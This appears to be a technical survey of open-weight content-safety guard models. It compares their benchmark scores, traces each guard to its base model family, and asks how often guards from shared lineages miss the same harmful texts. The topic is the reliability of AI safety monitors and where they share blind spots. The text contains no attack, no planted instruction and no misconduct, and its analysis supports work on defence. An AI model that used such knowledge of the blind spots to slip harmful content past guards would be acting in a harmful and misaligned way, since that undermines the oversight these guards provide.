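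DuoGuard's results show an even larger effect on a smaller base. Llama Guard 3 1B averaged 45.2 on the English tests, 30 points below the DuoGuard model that Deng and colleagues built on the same base, Llama 3.2 1B.

TRACE, published in August 2026, allows similar comparisons between guards from different companies. Wu and colleagues took 1,993 English and Chinese prompts from two public datasets, with unsafe prompts from S-Eval and safe ones from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Four models wrote reasoning and replies: Qwen3 8B, Google's Gemma 4 E4B, and a copy of each altered to stop it refusing. After discarding incomplete outputs, the team had 5,000 triples, each with a prompt, a model's reasoning and its reply.

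Three other models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi K2.5, labelled each part as safe or unsafe and quoted a passage to support the label. The majority vote decided the label, but if no model in the majority had quoted the text accurately, people relabelled the item.

| Guard | Base | Prompts | Reasoning | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 73.14 | 63.08 | 65.95 |
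| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 85.99 | 77.74 | 80.78 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Qwen3 8B | 88.43 | 75.73 | 83.64 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | Qwen3 8B | 88.27 | 84.26 | 86.11 |

Nemotron Safety Guard leads Llama Guard 3 by 13 to 15 points on all three kinds of text. NVIDIA started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, but BingoGuard's results suggest that this choice matters little. The gap more likely comes from the companies' different training data and harm categories.

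Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard score almost equally on prompts, but YuFeng-XGuard leads by 8.5 points on reasoning. Wu and colleagues point out that it had more than twice as many training examples. They call this evidence suggestive, not causal, because data quality and training details also differ. A lack of training on reasoning doesn't explain Qwen3Guard's lower score, because *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes training text from Qwen3, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 that included their reasoning. YuFeng-XGuard had some training on S-Eval, the source of TRACE's unsafe prompts. That should have helped it most on prompts, where it has no lead. AAIG also trained it to explain its verdicts, which may help with long texts, but nobody has tested this separately.

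### Do guards built on Qwen do better because of Qwen?

Wu and colleagues find that guards built on Qwen generally score higher than guards of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma, and they conclude that the base matters a great deal. The seven Qwen guards in TRACE do average 86.4 on prompts, compared with 66.8 for the ten others, leaving out the 8B PolyGuard, whose base is in dispute.

Most of that gap comes from two product lines, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. The other three guards are WildGuard (built on Mistral), Nemotron Safety Guard (built on Llama) and gpt-oss-safeguard (built on gpt-oss). Their prompt scores also average 86.4. The Qwen guards average three to four points more than these three on reasoning and replies, mainly because WildGuard does badly there.

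The 8B PolyGuard has the highest prompt score in TRACE, 91.2. If Wu and colleagues tested the Ministral version, that guard is built on a Mistral model.

Release dates complicate the comparison too. Every Qwen guard in TRACE dates from 2025 or 2026, while seven of the ten others date from 2023 or 2024. Developers of newer guards could draw on more publicly available safety data and examples of recent attacks. But a later date doesn't guarantee a good score. Llama Guard 4, from 2025, reached only 66.5 on prompts.

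Labelling policy can change a guard's score even when its weights stay the same. When Harsh and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard 4B's "controversial" verdicts as unsafe instead of safe, the share of unsafe texts it caught rose from 46.8% to 84.0%, its precision fell from 89.1% to 68.8%, and its F1 rose from 61.3 to 75.6. This choice had a larger effect than any of the base swaps for ordinary moderation.

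Correcting the test's labels can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues asked three people to review items that GuardReasoner had apparently got wrong, and showed them its explanations. With the corrected labels, GuardReasoner 8B's average on prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9, while the average for Llama Guard 3 8B, which has the same base, rose only from 68.5 to 69.4. The review favoured GuardReasoner because it started from that model's apparent errors.

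Qwen3 models wrote about half of the reasoning and replies in TRACE, which could make the texts easier for guards from the same family. Wu and colleagues' breakdown gives little support to this worry. On reasoning, Qwen3Guard 8B scored 75.6 on text from Qwen3 models and 76.1 on text from Gemma 4 models. YuFeng-XGuard 8B scored two points higher on the Qwen3 text, but ShieldGemma 9B, which has a Gemma base, scored almost ten points higher on it.

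The other worry is that one of the three annotators is a Qwen model. It could decide a label only when the other two disagreed, which limits its influence. But those items are probably the borderline ones, and Qwen models also labelled much of Qwen3Guard's training data. Wu and colleagues could measure the effect by rescoring the guards on only the items where the other two annotators agree.

Comparisons of one guard built on different bases are better evidence on this question, and they don't show a general advantage for Qwen. DuoGuard's Llama version scores between its two Qwen versions, and whether PolyGuard's Qwen or Ministral version does better depends on the data. *CompanionSafe* compares several starting points for CompanionGuard, using the same data, LoRA settings and random seed, and reports that Llama Guard 3 8B did better than both Qwen3 8B and Qwen3Guard 8B. The comparison with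 Qwen3Guard is fairer because both models were already guards, but it covers a single seed and a narrow task.

The best argument for Qwen as a base comes from small guards. In TRACE, the 0.6B version of YuFeng-XGuard scored 88.2 on prompts, higher than any guard with a confirmed non-Qwen base, including several more than ten times its size. AAIG distilled it from the 8B version, so its training may explain much of its score. DuoGuard's results suggest that a Llama model of about a billion weights could come close with equally good training, but TRACE includes no such guard.

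### Equal scores and shared mistakes

None of these scores shows whether two guards miss the same texts. F1 depends on how many mistakes a guard makes, not on which items it gets wrong. Suppose two guards check the same 100 harmful prompts and raise no false alarms on harmless ones:

| Which prompts they miss | Guard A misses | Guard B misses | F1 of A | F1 of B | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
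| The same ones | 20 | 20 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 20 |
| Entirely different ones | 20 | 20 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 0 |
| A's misses are all among B's | 10 | 30 | 94.7 | 82.4 | 10 |
| Entirely different ones | 10 | 30 | 94.7 | 82.4 | 0 |

In the top two rows the scores are identical, but an operator who blocks a prompt when either guard flags it would let 20 harmful prompts through in one case and none in the other. In the bottom two rows the scores are 12 points apart, but the guards still may not complement each other. If B misses every harmful prompt that A misses, adding B catches nothing new.

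In TRACE, two Meta guards have nearly equal F1 scores on reasoning but make different kinds of errors. Llama Guard 2 (63.7) errs mostly by flagging safe text, while Llama Guard 3 8B (63.1) errs mostly by passing unsafe text.

Sometimes published scores do prove that two guards differ. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives Llama Guard 3 8B an average F1 of 79.4 on English prompts and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, also based on Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 82.9. On HarmBench's prompts, however, they score 99.0 and 75.2. All of those prompts are harmful, so false alarms are impossible and the share a guard catches follows directly from its F1, written as a fraction:

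share caught = F1 / (2 − F1)

Llama Guard 3 therefore caught about 98% of the prompts and NemoGuard about 60%. At least 38% of the prompts must have got past NemoGuard but not Llama Guard 3. On ToxicChat, NemoGuard scores higher, at 75.6 to Llama Guard 3's 53.8. Two guards from the same pretraining run can thus give different verdicts on many prompts, which their average scores would not show. Counting how many of Llama Guard 3's few misses NemoGuard would have caught requires both guards' verdicts on every prompt.

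## Are the families independent of one another?

The Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Granite, Qwen and gpt-oss families are not fully independent. No guard's base model from one of these families is known to contain weights from another, but their developers train on much of the same public web, and language models from different companies give the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict.

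### Links that a guard's model card won't show

Families can be connected in three ways. One is through shared weights, when a developer starts from another developer's checkpoint. The newer models then belong to the older lineage. For example, AprielGuard's base model has a ServiceNow name, but its weights come from Mistral.

A developer can also train on text that another developer's model generated. The new model receives no weights from the other model, but it can learn that model's factual errors and the biases in its judgements. The link is weaker when one model's labels determine which web pages go into another model's training data.

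The third link is shared source text. If two developers collect mostly the same web pages, and those pages rarely explain a drug's street name, their models may both fail to recognise the name.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* treats this kind of sharing as a matter of degree and notes that models from different vendors typically still share source text. A guard's model card usually names only the direct base model, so an operator has to check the base model's documentation for anything further back.

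### What do developers disclose about pretraining?

Meta has become less specific about the sources of its training data. *LLaMA* (2023), its report on the first Llama models, names each source and gives its share. The web archive Common Crawl supplied 67% of the text, and C4, a cleaned dataset made from the same archive, supplied 15%. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues mention only "publicly available sources" and say that none of the data came from Meta's products or services. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the mix by subject (about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text) but doesn't list the datasets. Meta's model card for Llama 4 adds licensed data and public posts from Instagram and Facebook, which rivals are unlikely to have in the same quantity.

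Llama 2 also helped to select Llama 3's training text. Meta used Llama 2's chat model to label sample web pages by whether they met Meta's quality requirements, then trained small classifiers on the labels and used them to score other pages. Llama 3 probably has none of Llama 2's weights, but its training data depended partly on Llama 2's labels.

Google lists web documents, code and scientific articles as training data sources for Gemma 2, but *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it does not disclose their proportions. Google also does not name the teacher model for Gemma 3.

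Mistral discloses the least about its training data. It has published neither a token count nor a list of sources for Mistral 7B. NVIDIA researchers Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, put that model's training data at 8 trillion tokens but give no figure for Mistral NeMo. *Ministral 3* describes the pruning and distillation in detail but says little about the training text, except that some of it came with images.

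IBM is more open about its training data. It reports training Granite 3.0 on about 12 trillion tokens and names many of the public datasets it used, though it also used proprietary data.

Alibaba describes its synthetic training data but doesn't name the sources of the rest. According to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), two Qwen2 models generated some of Qwen2.5's training text. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5 models generated trillions of tokens for Qwen3, including textbooks, question-answer pairs, and code. Guards built on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are therefore connected through synthetic data, even if Alibaba started both generations from random weights.

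OpenAI describes the training data for gpt-oss as trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. It doesn't give an exact count or list the sources.

| Base models | Tokens | What the developer discloses | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | Public sources, no data from Meta's products | Names and shares of sources |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 | About 15 trillion | Shares by subject; filtering with Llama 2's labels | Names of sources |
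| Llama 4 Scout | About 40 trillion | Public, licensed and Meta product data | Shares of each |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 8 or 13 trillion, depending on size | Types of source; a teacher for the two smaller sizes | Shares of sources |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 trillion | Text and images; use of a teacher | The teacher's name |
| Mistral 7B, Mistral NeMo | Not published | Almost nothing | Sources and synthetic data |
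| Ministral 3 | 1 to 3 trillion, after pruning | Mistral Small 3.1 as parent and teacher | Sources |
| Granite 3.0 | About 12 trillion | Many datasets by name | Details of the proprietary data |
| Qwen2.5 | 18 trillion | Synthetic text from Qwen2 models | Names and shares of sources |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 119 languages; synthetic text from Qwen2.5 models | Names and shares of sources |
| gpt-oss | "Trillions" | Text only; main subjects | Exact count, sources, share of synthetic text |

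These disclosures make a large overlap in web text very likely, but nobody can measure it from them. Outsiders can infer a little from a model's tokenizer. Developers usually build one by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of symbols in a sample of text, so the order of the merges reflects what the sample contained. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses this order to estimate the mix of training data. For the first Llama models, it estimated a much larger share of books than Meta had reported, perhaps because Meta trained the tokenizer and the models on different text.

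The families may also share gaps because their developers remove similar material. Meta excluded websites from Llama 3's training data if it had ranked them as harmful or they were known for adult content. Alibaba labelled more than 30 trillion tokens for safety, among other qualities, to help it filter and mix the data. Such filters could mean that several base models see too little of the same slang, which a guard needs to recognise, but no published work has measured this effect.

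### Documented links between companies

NVIDIA has links to two of the families. It developed Mistral NeMo 12B with Mistral. Sreenivas and colleagues later pruned that model to 8 billion weights and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to about 4 billion. NVIDIA calls the resulting models Minitron and retrained them all on one of its own datasets, but their weights come from two companies' pretraining runs. None of the guards traced so far is built on a Minitron model, but a developer who used one could easily give the impression that the guard's lineage began at NVIDIA.

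Although NVIDIA and Mistral developed Mistral NeMo together, NVIDIA's researchers don't seem to have had free access to Mistral's data. Sreenivas and colleagues say that Mistral NeMo and Llama 3.1 8B were pretrained on different proprietary datasets, neither of which they could use. Different datasets can still contain many of the same web pages.

Llama 3 has a smaller link to OpenAI. About 100,000 of the 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary come from tiktoken, OpenAI's published tokenizer. *Data Mixture Inference* identifies this part as the merge list of GPT-3.5, to which Meta added 27,744 merges. Copying a vocabulary transfers no weights, but it makes two models split text in similar places, which might give them similar trouble with deliberately misspelled words.

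Weights have passed between Meta's and Mistral's models at least once. The weight test described earlier linked Miqu 70B, a leaked Mistral model, to Llama 2 70B. No guard covered here descends from Miqu, but the case shows that models from different developers don't always come from separate pretraining runs.

Alibaba names only its own models as having generated pretraining text, and the teacher models Mistral names are also its own. Most documented uses of rivals' outputs are in safety training. For example, IBM used Mistral's Mixtral to generate prompts for Granite Guardian.

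Other links are only suspected. Chatbots have written a growing share of the web, so a developer who trains on recent pages has probably trained on rivals' outputs without intending to. The disclosures above don't include how much of this text remained after filtering.

Kim and colleagues found that two general models, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in one test and chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers know of no public statement that connects the two models. Shared weights would explain such a close match, but this is a suspicion without confirmation from either company.

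### Why is a shared architecture a weaker link than shared weights?

Llama 3 8B and Ministral 3 8B have almost the same design. Both represent each token with 4,096 numbers, have 14,336 units in each feedforward block and use the same number of attention heads. Ministral differs mainly in having 34 layers instead of 32 and a slightly larger vocabulary. Yet Mistral made Ministral 3 8B from Mistral Small 3.1, which is not a Llama model.

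An architecture specifies which calculations a network performs and how many weights it has, but not the values of those weights, which hold what the model has learned. Two developers who start from different random weights and train on different text will end up with different values, even if every matrix has the same shape. The Llama 3 report attributes the improvement over Llama 2 mainly to better data and larger-scale training, since the architecture had changed little.

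Models that do share weights agree much more closely. In one of Kim and colleagues' datasets, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, while the average for all pairs of models was 60%. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta left the language model's weights unchanged when it added vision, so the two models were probably nearly the same network on text questions.

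Many models on public leaderboards are fine-tuned copies of a few popular checkpoints, so models with the same architecture often share an ancestor. The 8-point effect that Kim and colleagues found for a shared architecture may therefore come partly from shared weights. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary evidence that switching to Mamba, a different architecture that IBM partly adopted for Granite 4.0, may not be enough to make a model's mistakes more distinctive.

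### How often do general models give the same wrong answer?

Kim and colleagues used three datasets. The largest covers 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard, each of which answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average. If models picked at random among the wrong options, the rate would be 13%. The second dataset, from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, has 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the rate there was 60%, against 33% by chance. In the third, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their errors relative to human ratings were also strongly correlated.

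Most of the agreement doesn't depend on a shared developer. On the Hugging Face questions, the researchers' statistical model implies that two models of average accuracy, with different developers and architectures, would choose the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, which is 27 points above chance. Sharing both a developer and an architecture adds about 14 points. On Helm, a shared developer adds only 2 points. Two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13 points more often.

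The figures for chance are probably too low, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question coincide. They then calculated

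κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where agreement is the share of cases with at least one wrong model in which both gave the same wrong answer. A κ of zero means no more agreement than expected.

The researchers also measured how differently the models write, by compressing their answers to unrelated prompts. If C(x) is the compressed size of one text, C(y) that of another and C(xy) that of the two joined together, the distance between them is

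(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose the two texts compress to 100 and 120 kilobytes separately. If the joined text compresses to 130 kilobytes, they share many patterns and the distance is 0.25. If it compresses to 210, the distance is 0.92. After correcting for how often each character appears, Tieman and Markou found an average κ of 0.167 among the pairs of models that wrote most alike and 0.086 among the pairs that wrote most differently. The pairs that wrote most differently still had about half as much excess agreement as the most similar pairs.

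Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, so companies reusing their own weights can't explain the trend.

Studies of other tasks also find correlated errors but can't isolate the cause. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It suggests overlapping web text as one explanation, but an event that surprised everyone would also produce correlated errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests numerical estimates and reports error correlations of 0.59 between different models and 0.91 between two answers from the same model. Similar training text could explain the first figure, but so could the choice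 of questions or mistakes in the answer key.

### Do these results carry over to judging harm?

When two models choose the same wrong answer to a question with ten options, the match is informative because there were nine wrong answers to choose from. A guard that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" has just one possible wrong answer for each prompt, so two guards that are both wrong always agree. This makes Kim and colleagues' measure useless for such guards, and the relevant test is whether they are wrong about the same texts.

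For labels with two values, the measure that Goel and colleagues use reduces to

k = (c − e) / (1 − e)

with e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the two guards' accuracies, c is the share of texts on which both are right or both are wrong, and e is the value of c expected if their errors were unrelated. When the guards are equally accurate, k equals the correlation between their errors, the ρ in the earlier formula for running two guards together.

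Errors on an exam usually come from missing knowledge or faulty reasoning, while a guard's verdict also depends on its policy and its cut-off. Llama Guard 2 erred mostly by flagging safe text when Wu and colleagues tested it on reasoning. Such a guard may rarely make the same mistakes as one that errs mostly by passing unsafe text, even if their base models know the same things. But guards from different families can also acquire the same errors after pretraining, from shared safety datasets or labelling models. Guards' errors could therefore be more or less correlated than their base models' errors.

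The closest evidence comes from models that act as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked five models to choose the better of two replies: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 mini. The first four, or versions of them, are the bases of guards such as Llama Guard 3, PolyGuard, CoPE-A and WildGuard. Each model judged with two kinds of prompt, which made ten judges. The researchers converted the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

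n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

On a general test, the ten judges had a correlation (ρ) of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safety, they were equivalent to 2.9. With only one prompt per model, the five judges had a correlation of 0.29 on the safety data and were equivalent to 2.3. This is good evidence that models from these families share errors on a task close to a guard's. But the judges had no guard training, and choosing the better of two replies isn't the same as deciding whether one reply is harmful. They were also right only about 65% of the time on the safety data, far below a good guard's usual accuracy.

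Models built on different bases still seem to make correlated errors when they are fine-tuned on the same data. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained eight language models, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, to classify the sentiment of financial news. The models' errors were widely correlated. Li and colleagues attribute this to the similar architecture of language models, but all eight were trained on the same 900 or so examples, which could explain the correlation equally well.

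Guards built on encoders may make different mistakes from guards built on text generators. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) found that text generators tended to misclassify the same documents in its text classification tasks, while the encoder RoBERTa made different mistakes. The paper suggests that RoBERTa relies more on its fine-tuning examples and less on its pretraining. If guards behave the same way, pairing a generator with an encoder could make their errors more independent than pairing generators from two families.

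### Separate runs on much the same text

Separate pretraining runs produce different models. In Mistral's tests of pretrained models, Gemma 3 4B correctly answered 64.0% of the general knowledge questions in TriviaQA and Qwen3 4B answered 53.0%, so Gemma was right and Qwen wrong on at least 11% of the questions. Qwen did better in mathematics, scoring 40.5 to Gemma's 29.4. Two guards built on these models would start with different knowledge, and one might recognise a slang term or a chemical that the other doesn't.

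Hossain and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained two judges from the same Qwen model, changing only the random seed, and the correlation between the judges' errors was 0.36 to 0.39. The average correlation between judges built on different models was 0.24, which is lower but still well above zero.

Some of the remaining correlation would exist even if two families had no training text in common, because some inputs are hard for any model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* takes this point from research on software reliability. Suppose neither guard ever misses the easier half of harmful prompts, but each has a 20% chance of missing any prompt in the harder half. Each guard then misses 10% overall. Even if their misses on the hard prompts are independent, both guards miss 2% of all harmful prompts, twice the 1% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates.

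The same thing happens with human work. Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written independently to the same specification and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Training on the same web text probably adds to the overlap between models, because a term that is rare on the web is likely to be unfamiliar to all of them. Correlations between models can't show how much of the overlap comes from shared text and how much from inherently difficult inputs.

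## How many independent lineages remain?

Thirty-nine guards that start from text generators belong to eight model families, and 23 of them are built on Llama or Qwen. Because of this concentration, the guards are about as varied as if they were spread evenly over 4.7 families. Counting separate pretraining efforts instead of families gives a higher number, probably 17 to 19. All of these numbers depend on what counts as one guard and what counts as one origin.

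### What to count

This count includes a guard if its developer trained it to classify unsafe content and it is not available only as a closed service. Published comparisons often mix guards with other systems. *BELLS-O* (2026) covers Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian 3.3 alongside Anthropic's Claude models, general-purpose Ministral models, and moderation services from Microsoft and Lakera. Outsiders can't trace the closed services to a pretraining run.

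Papers shorten the names of guard models differently. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard v3 is "NemotronGuard" in the TRACE comparison by Wu and colleagues, "Nemotron Safety" in the one by Harsh and colleagues, and "Nemotron-Safety" in *Shieldstral*. Adding up the names across these papers would count this guard three times.

Counting each size or version as a separate guard gives more weight to publishers that release more of them. This is reasonable for someone choosing among downloadable models, but it exaggerates how many separate products use a family.

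A guard model's origin can be defined as its base model's publisher, family, named release (such as Llama 3.1) or pretraining run. Runs usually outnumber releases because developers tend to pretrain each model size separately, but two releases can share a run, as Llama 3.1 and 3.2 do.

A plain count treats a family with one guard like a family with ten. The effective number corrects for this:

effective number = 1 / Σp² = n² / Σm²

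Here p is each family's share of the guards, m is the number of guards in that family and n is the total number of guards. Ten guards spread evenly over five families give a result of 5. If six of the ten were in one family and the other four families had one each, the result would be 100/40, or 2.5.

### The count on TRACE's list

Wu and colleagues give a base model for each of the 18 guards in TRACE. Eight are on Qwen, six on Llama, two on Gemma, and one each on Mistral and gpt-oss. The effective number of families is therefore

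18² / (8² + 6² + 2² + 1² + 1²) = 324/106 ≈ 3.1

The 18 models share nine names. Counting each name once leaves four on Qwen, two on Llama and one on each of the other three families, for an effective number of 81/23, or about 3.5. This is higher than the figure for all 18 models, mainly because Llama Guard's five models and Qwen3Guard's three now count as one guard each.

Other units of origin give quite different answers for the same 18 models:

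| Unit of origin | How many | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 9 | 6.5 |
| Publisher | 7 | 4.5 |
| Family | 5 | 3.1 |
| Named release | 10 | 6.8 |
| Pretraining run | 13 or 14 | 9.5 or 11.6 |

There are fewer publishers than guards because Alibaba made three of the nine: Octopus, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard. The guards are built on ten named model releases, including four generations of Llama plus Llama 3.2. There were more pretraining runs than releases, mostly because the Qwen and Gemma guards come in several sizes with separately pretrained bases. The total is 13 runs if Llama 3.1 8B continued training from Llama 3 8B, and 14 if it didn't.

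The family count is the most cautious of these because two separately pretrained models from one developer count as a single origin. The run count leaves out everything such models share apart from weights. If an operator picks two different models from TRACE at random, there is a 29% chance that both come from the same family.

The result changes slightly if the 8B PolyGuard, whose base is disputed, is the Ministral version, as its developers' account suggests. Qwen would then have seven models and Mistral two, the effective number of families would be 3.4, and the number of named releases would rise to eleven. The number of runs would stay the same because no other guard on the list uses either candidate base.

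TRACE also leaves out IBM's Granite Guardian. Adding it as one more name would bring the number of families to six and the effective number by name to 100/24, or about 4.2.

### Do other lists agree?

| List | Guards counted | Families | Largest family | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, every model | 18 | 5 | Qwen, 8 | 3.1 |
| TRACE, every name | 9 | 5 | Qwen, 4 | 3.5 |
| Harsh and colleagues | 11 | 7 | Llama and Qwen, 3 each | 5.3 |
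| *Shieldstral* | 10 | 5 | Gemma, 3 | 4.5 |

Harsh and colleagues tested one model per name and included guards built on Granite and InternLM2, so their list looks much more varied than TRACE's. Its effective number of families is 5.3 without their three encoder guards. Including those guards raises the effective number to 7.0 and brings the list to nine families.

*Shieldstral* compares more guards built on Gemma than on any other family, partly because it also tests guards for images. (This count covers Shieldstral and nine of its ten rivals. It excludes the tenth, OmniGuard, because the paper doesn't give its base model.) Most of the disagreement between the lists therefore comes from which guards the researchers chose to test.

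### The guards in one table

The table groups all sizes of a guard in one row. A new version shares the earlier version's row if its base is known to be the same or to continue the earlier base's pretraining. Otherwise, it has its own row. Granite Guardian 3.0 to 3.3 therefore share a row, while version 4.1 has its own. This keeps a publisher from counting more heavily because it releases frequent updates. A guard with versions on several families appears under its main one. "Lineage" refers to the release where pretraining began.

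The evidence is "strong" if the developer identifies the base, "fair" if a step depends on inference or another team's description, and "weak" if the identification relies mainly on names and sizes.

| Guard | Publisher | Year | Direct base | Lineage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | 2023 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 | Strong |
| Aegis | NVIDIA | 2024 | Llama Guard | Llama 2 | Strong |
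| HarmBench classifier | Center for AI Safety | 2024 | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 | Strong |
| Llama Guard 2 | Meta | 2024 | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 | Fair |
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B; Llama 3.2 1B and 11B Vision | Llama 3.1 | Strong |
| GuardReasoner | Researchers | 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B; Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Llama 3.1 | Strong |
| BingoGuard | Researchers | 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 | Strong |
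| NemoGuard, Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | NVIDIA | 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 | Strong |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | Roblox | 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 | Strong |
| LR-Guard | Researchers | 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 | Strong |
| CompanionGuard | Researchers | 2026 | Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 | Strong |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 2025 | Llama 4 Scout, pruned | Llama 4 | Strong |
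| PolyGuard | Carnegie Mellon and Ai2 | 2025 | Qwen2.5 0.5B and 7B Instruct | Qwen2.5 | Strong |
| DuoGuard | Researchers | 2025 | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 | Strong |
| RSafe | Researchers | 2025 | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Qwen2.5 | Strong |
| Octopus | Alibaba | 2026 | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 | Fair |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 2025 | Qwen3 0.6B, 4B and 8B | Qwen3 | Strong |
| DynaGuard | University of Maryland and Capital One | 2025 | Qwen3 | Qwen3 | Fair |
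| YuFeng-XGuard | Alibaba | 2026 | Qwen3 0.6B and 8B | Qwen3 | Fair |
| AdaGuard | Researchers | 2026 | Qwen3Guard-Gen | Qwen3 | Strong |
| UniGuard | Researchers | 2026 | Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B | Qwen3 | Strong |
| HaloGuard 1.0 and 2.0 | Astroware AI | 2026 | Qwen3.5 0.8B; 4B version unconfirmed | Qwen3.5 | Fair |
| PGuard | Alibaba | 2026 | Qwen3.5 9B and 122B, frozen | Qwen3.5 | Strong |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2024 | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | Gemma 2 | Strong |
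| CoPE-A | Zentropi | 2025 | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 | Strong |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Google | 2025 | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 | Strong |
| Nemotron Content Safety (Reasoning 4B, 3 and 3.5) | NVIDIA | 2025 | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 | Strong |
| CoPE-B-A4B | Zentropi | 2026 | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Gemma 4 | Strong |
| MD-Judge, first version | Researchers | 2024 | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B | Strong |
| WildGuard | Ai2 | 2024 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Mistral 7B | Fair |
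| AprielGuard | ServiceNow | 2025 | Smaller Apriel-1.5 model | Mistral NeMo | Fair |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | 2026 | Ministral 3 3B | Mistral Small 3 | Strong |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 to 3.3 | IBM | 2024 | Granite 3.0 to 3.3 | Granite 3 | Strong |
| SGuard-v1 | Samsung SDS | 2025 | Granite 3.3 2B | Granite 3 | Strong |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | IBM | 2026 | Granite 4.1 8B | Granite 4.1 | Strong |
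| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 2025 | gpt-oss 20B and 120B | gpt-oss | Strong |
| MD-Judge, later version | Researchers | 2024 | InternLM2 7B | InternLM2 | Fair |
| Kanana Safeguard | Kakao | 2025 | Kanana 8B | Kanana | Weak |
| K-SafeGuard | MarkrAI | 2025 or 2026 | Kanana 1.5 8B | Kanana | Strong |
| ShieldLM | Tsinghua University | 2024 | ChatGLM3, InternLM2, Baichuan2 and Qwen | Four families | Fair |
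| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Meta | 2025 | mDeBERTaV3; DeBERTa-xsmall | DeBERTa encoders | Strong |
| Opir | Knowledgator and Wordcab | 2026 | DeBERTaV3 and mDeBERTaV3; Ettin and mmBERT for small versions | Several encoders | Strong |
| GLiGuard | Fastino | 2026 | Probably DeBERTaV3 | DeBERTa encoders | Weak |
| EthicalEye | Researchers | 2024 | XLM-RoBERTa | XLM-RoBERTa | Fair |
| MetaHateBERT | Researchers | 2024 | BERT | BERT | Fair |

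The first 39 rows are the guards on text generators with one main family. ShieldLM has no main version among its four, so the arithmetic leaves it out, along with the encoder guards in the last five rows. The 39 guards divide into 12 on Llama, 11 on Qwen, five on Gemma, four on Mistral, three on Granite, two on Kanana, and one each on gpt-oss and InternLM2. The effective number of families is

39² / (12² + 11² + 5² + 4² + 3² + 2² + 1² + 1²) = 1,521/321 ≈ 4.7

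The effective number is less certain because five guards have unidentified bases. These are PolicyLM-1.7B, PolicyGuard-4B, AgentDoG, GuardReasoner-Omni and CoPE-B-S1. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) introduced the last of these in October. Its base can't be inferred from the CoPE name, because Zentropi has already moved the series from Gemma 2 to Gemma 4. If all five were built on Llama, or all on Qwen, the effective number would fall to about 4.2. If each were built on a separate family not already counted, it would rise to 5.9.

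### How many generations were pretrained afresh?

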